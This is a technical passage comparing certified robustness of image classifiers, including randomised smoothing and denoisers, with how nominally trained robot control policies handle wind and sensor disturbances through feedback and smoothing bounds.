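Randomised smoothing is the closest counterpart to a certificate after nominal training. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives that answer with probability p above one half, then no change to the image of total length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the most common answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that length is 0.58. An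 ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, but a separate network, called a denoiser, can remove the noise first, so the classifier needs no training on noise or attacks. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

In both fields, a designer can train a network without attacks and prove afterwards what it withstands, and a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. The analogy with robots fails in two ways once the network acts repeatedly on a moving robot.

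A wrong command changes the state from which a robot must act next, so its errors carry over from step to step, unlike a classifier's mistake on one image, which does not affect the next. A policy that ignores its sensors is immune to attacks on them, but the robot soon falls over because it cannot correct its errors.

Second, feedback can also remove errors. A robot must correct its own errors to stay on its path even in calm air, so nominal training rewards the same property that limits the effect of wind. A classifier has no similar mechanism, so training it for accuracy on unchanged images does not reward error correction. Melis and colleagues trained one student network only on unchanged images, with a robust network as its teacher. The student correctly classified 81.32% of unchanged images, but only 0.52% of attacked images, in which each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels.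 Experience with classifiers therefore understates how well nominally trained robots cope with forces.

Research on classifiers is a better guide to sensor disturbances than to other kinds. A policy that takes camera images contains a network much like a classifier, and a small change in the image may produce a large change in the command. The error bound for wrong readings depends on L, the most that the command can change per unit change of input. Smoothing, which averages the policy's commands over readings with added noise, bounds L for any policy whose commands stay within ±U. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then L is at most 0.8U/σ. For U = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives L ≤ 8. But averaging changes the policy, so the engineer has to prove contraction for the averaged policy, not the original one.
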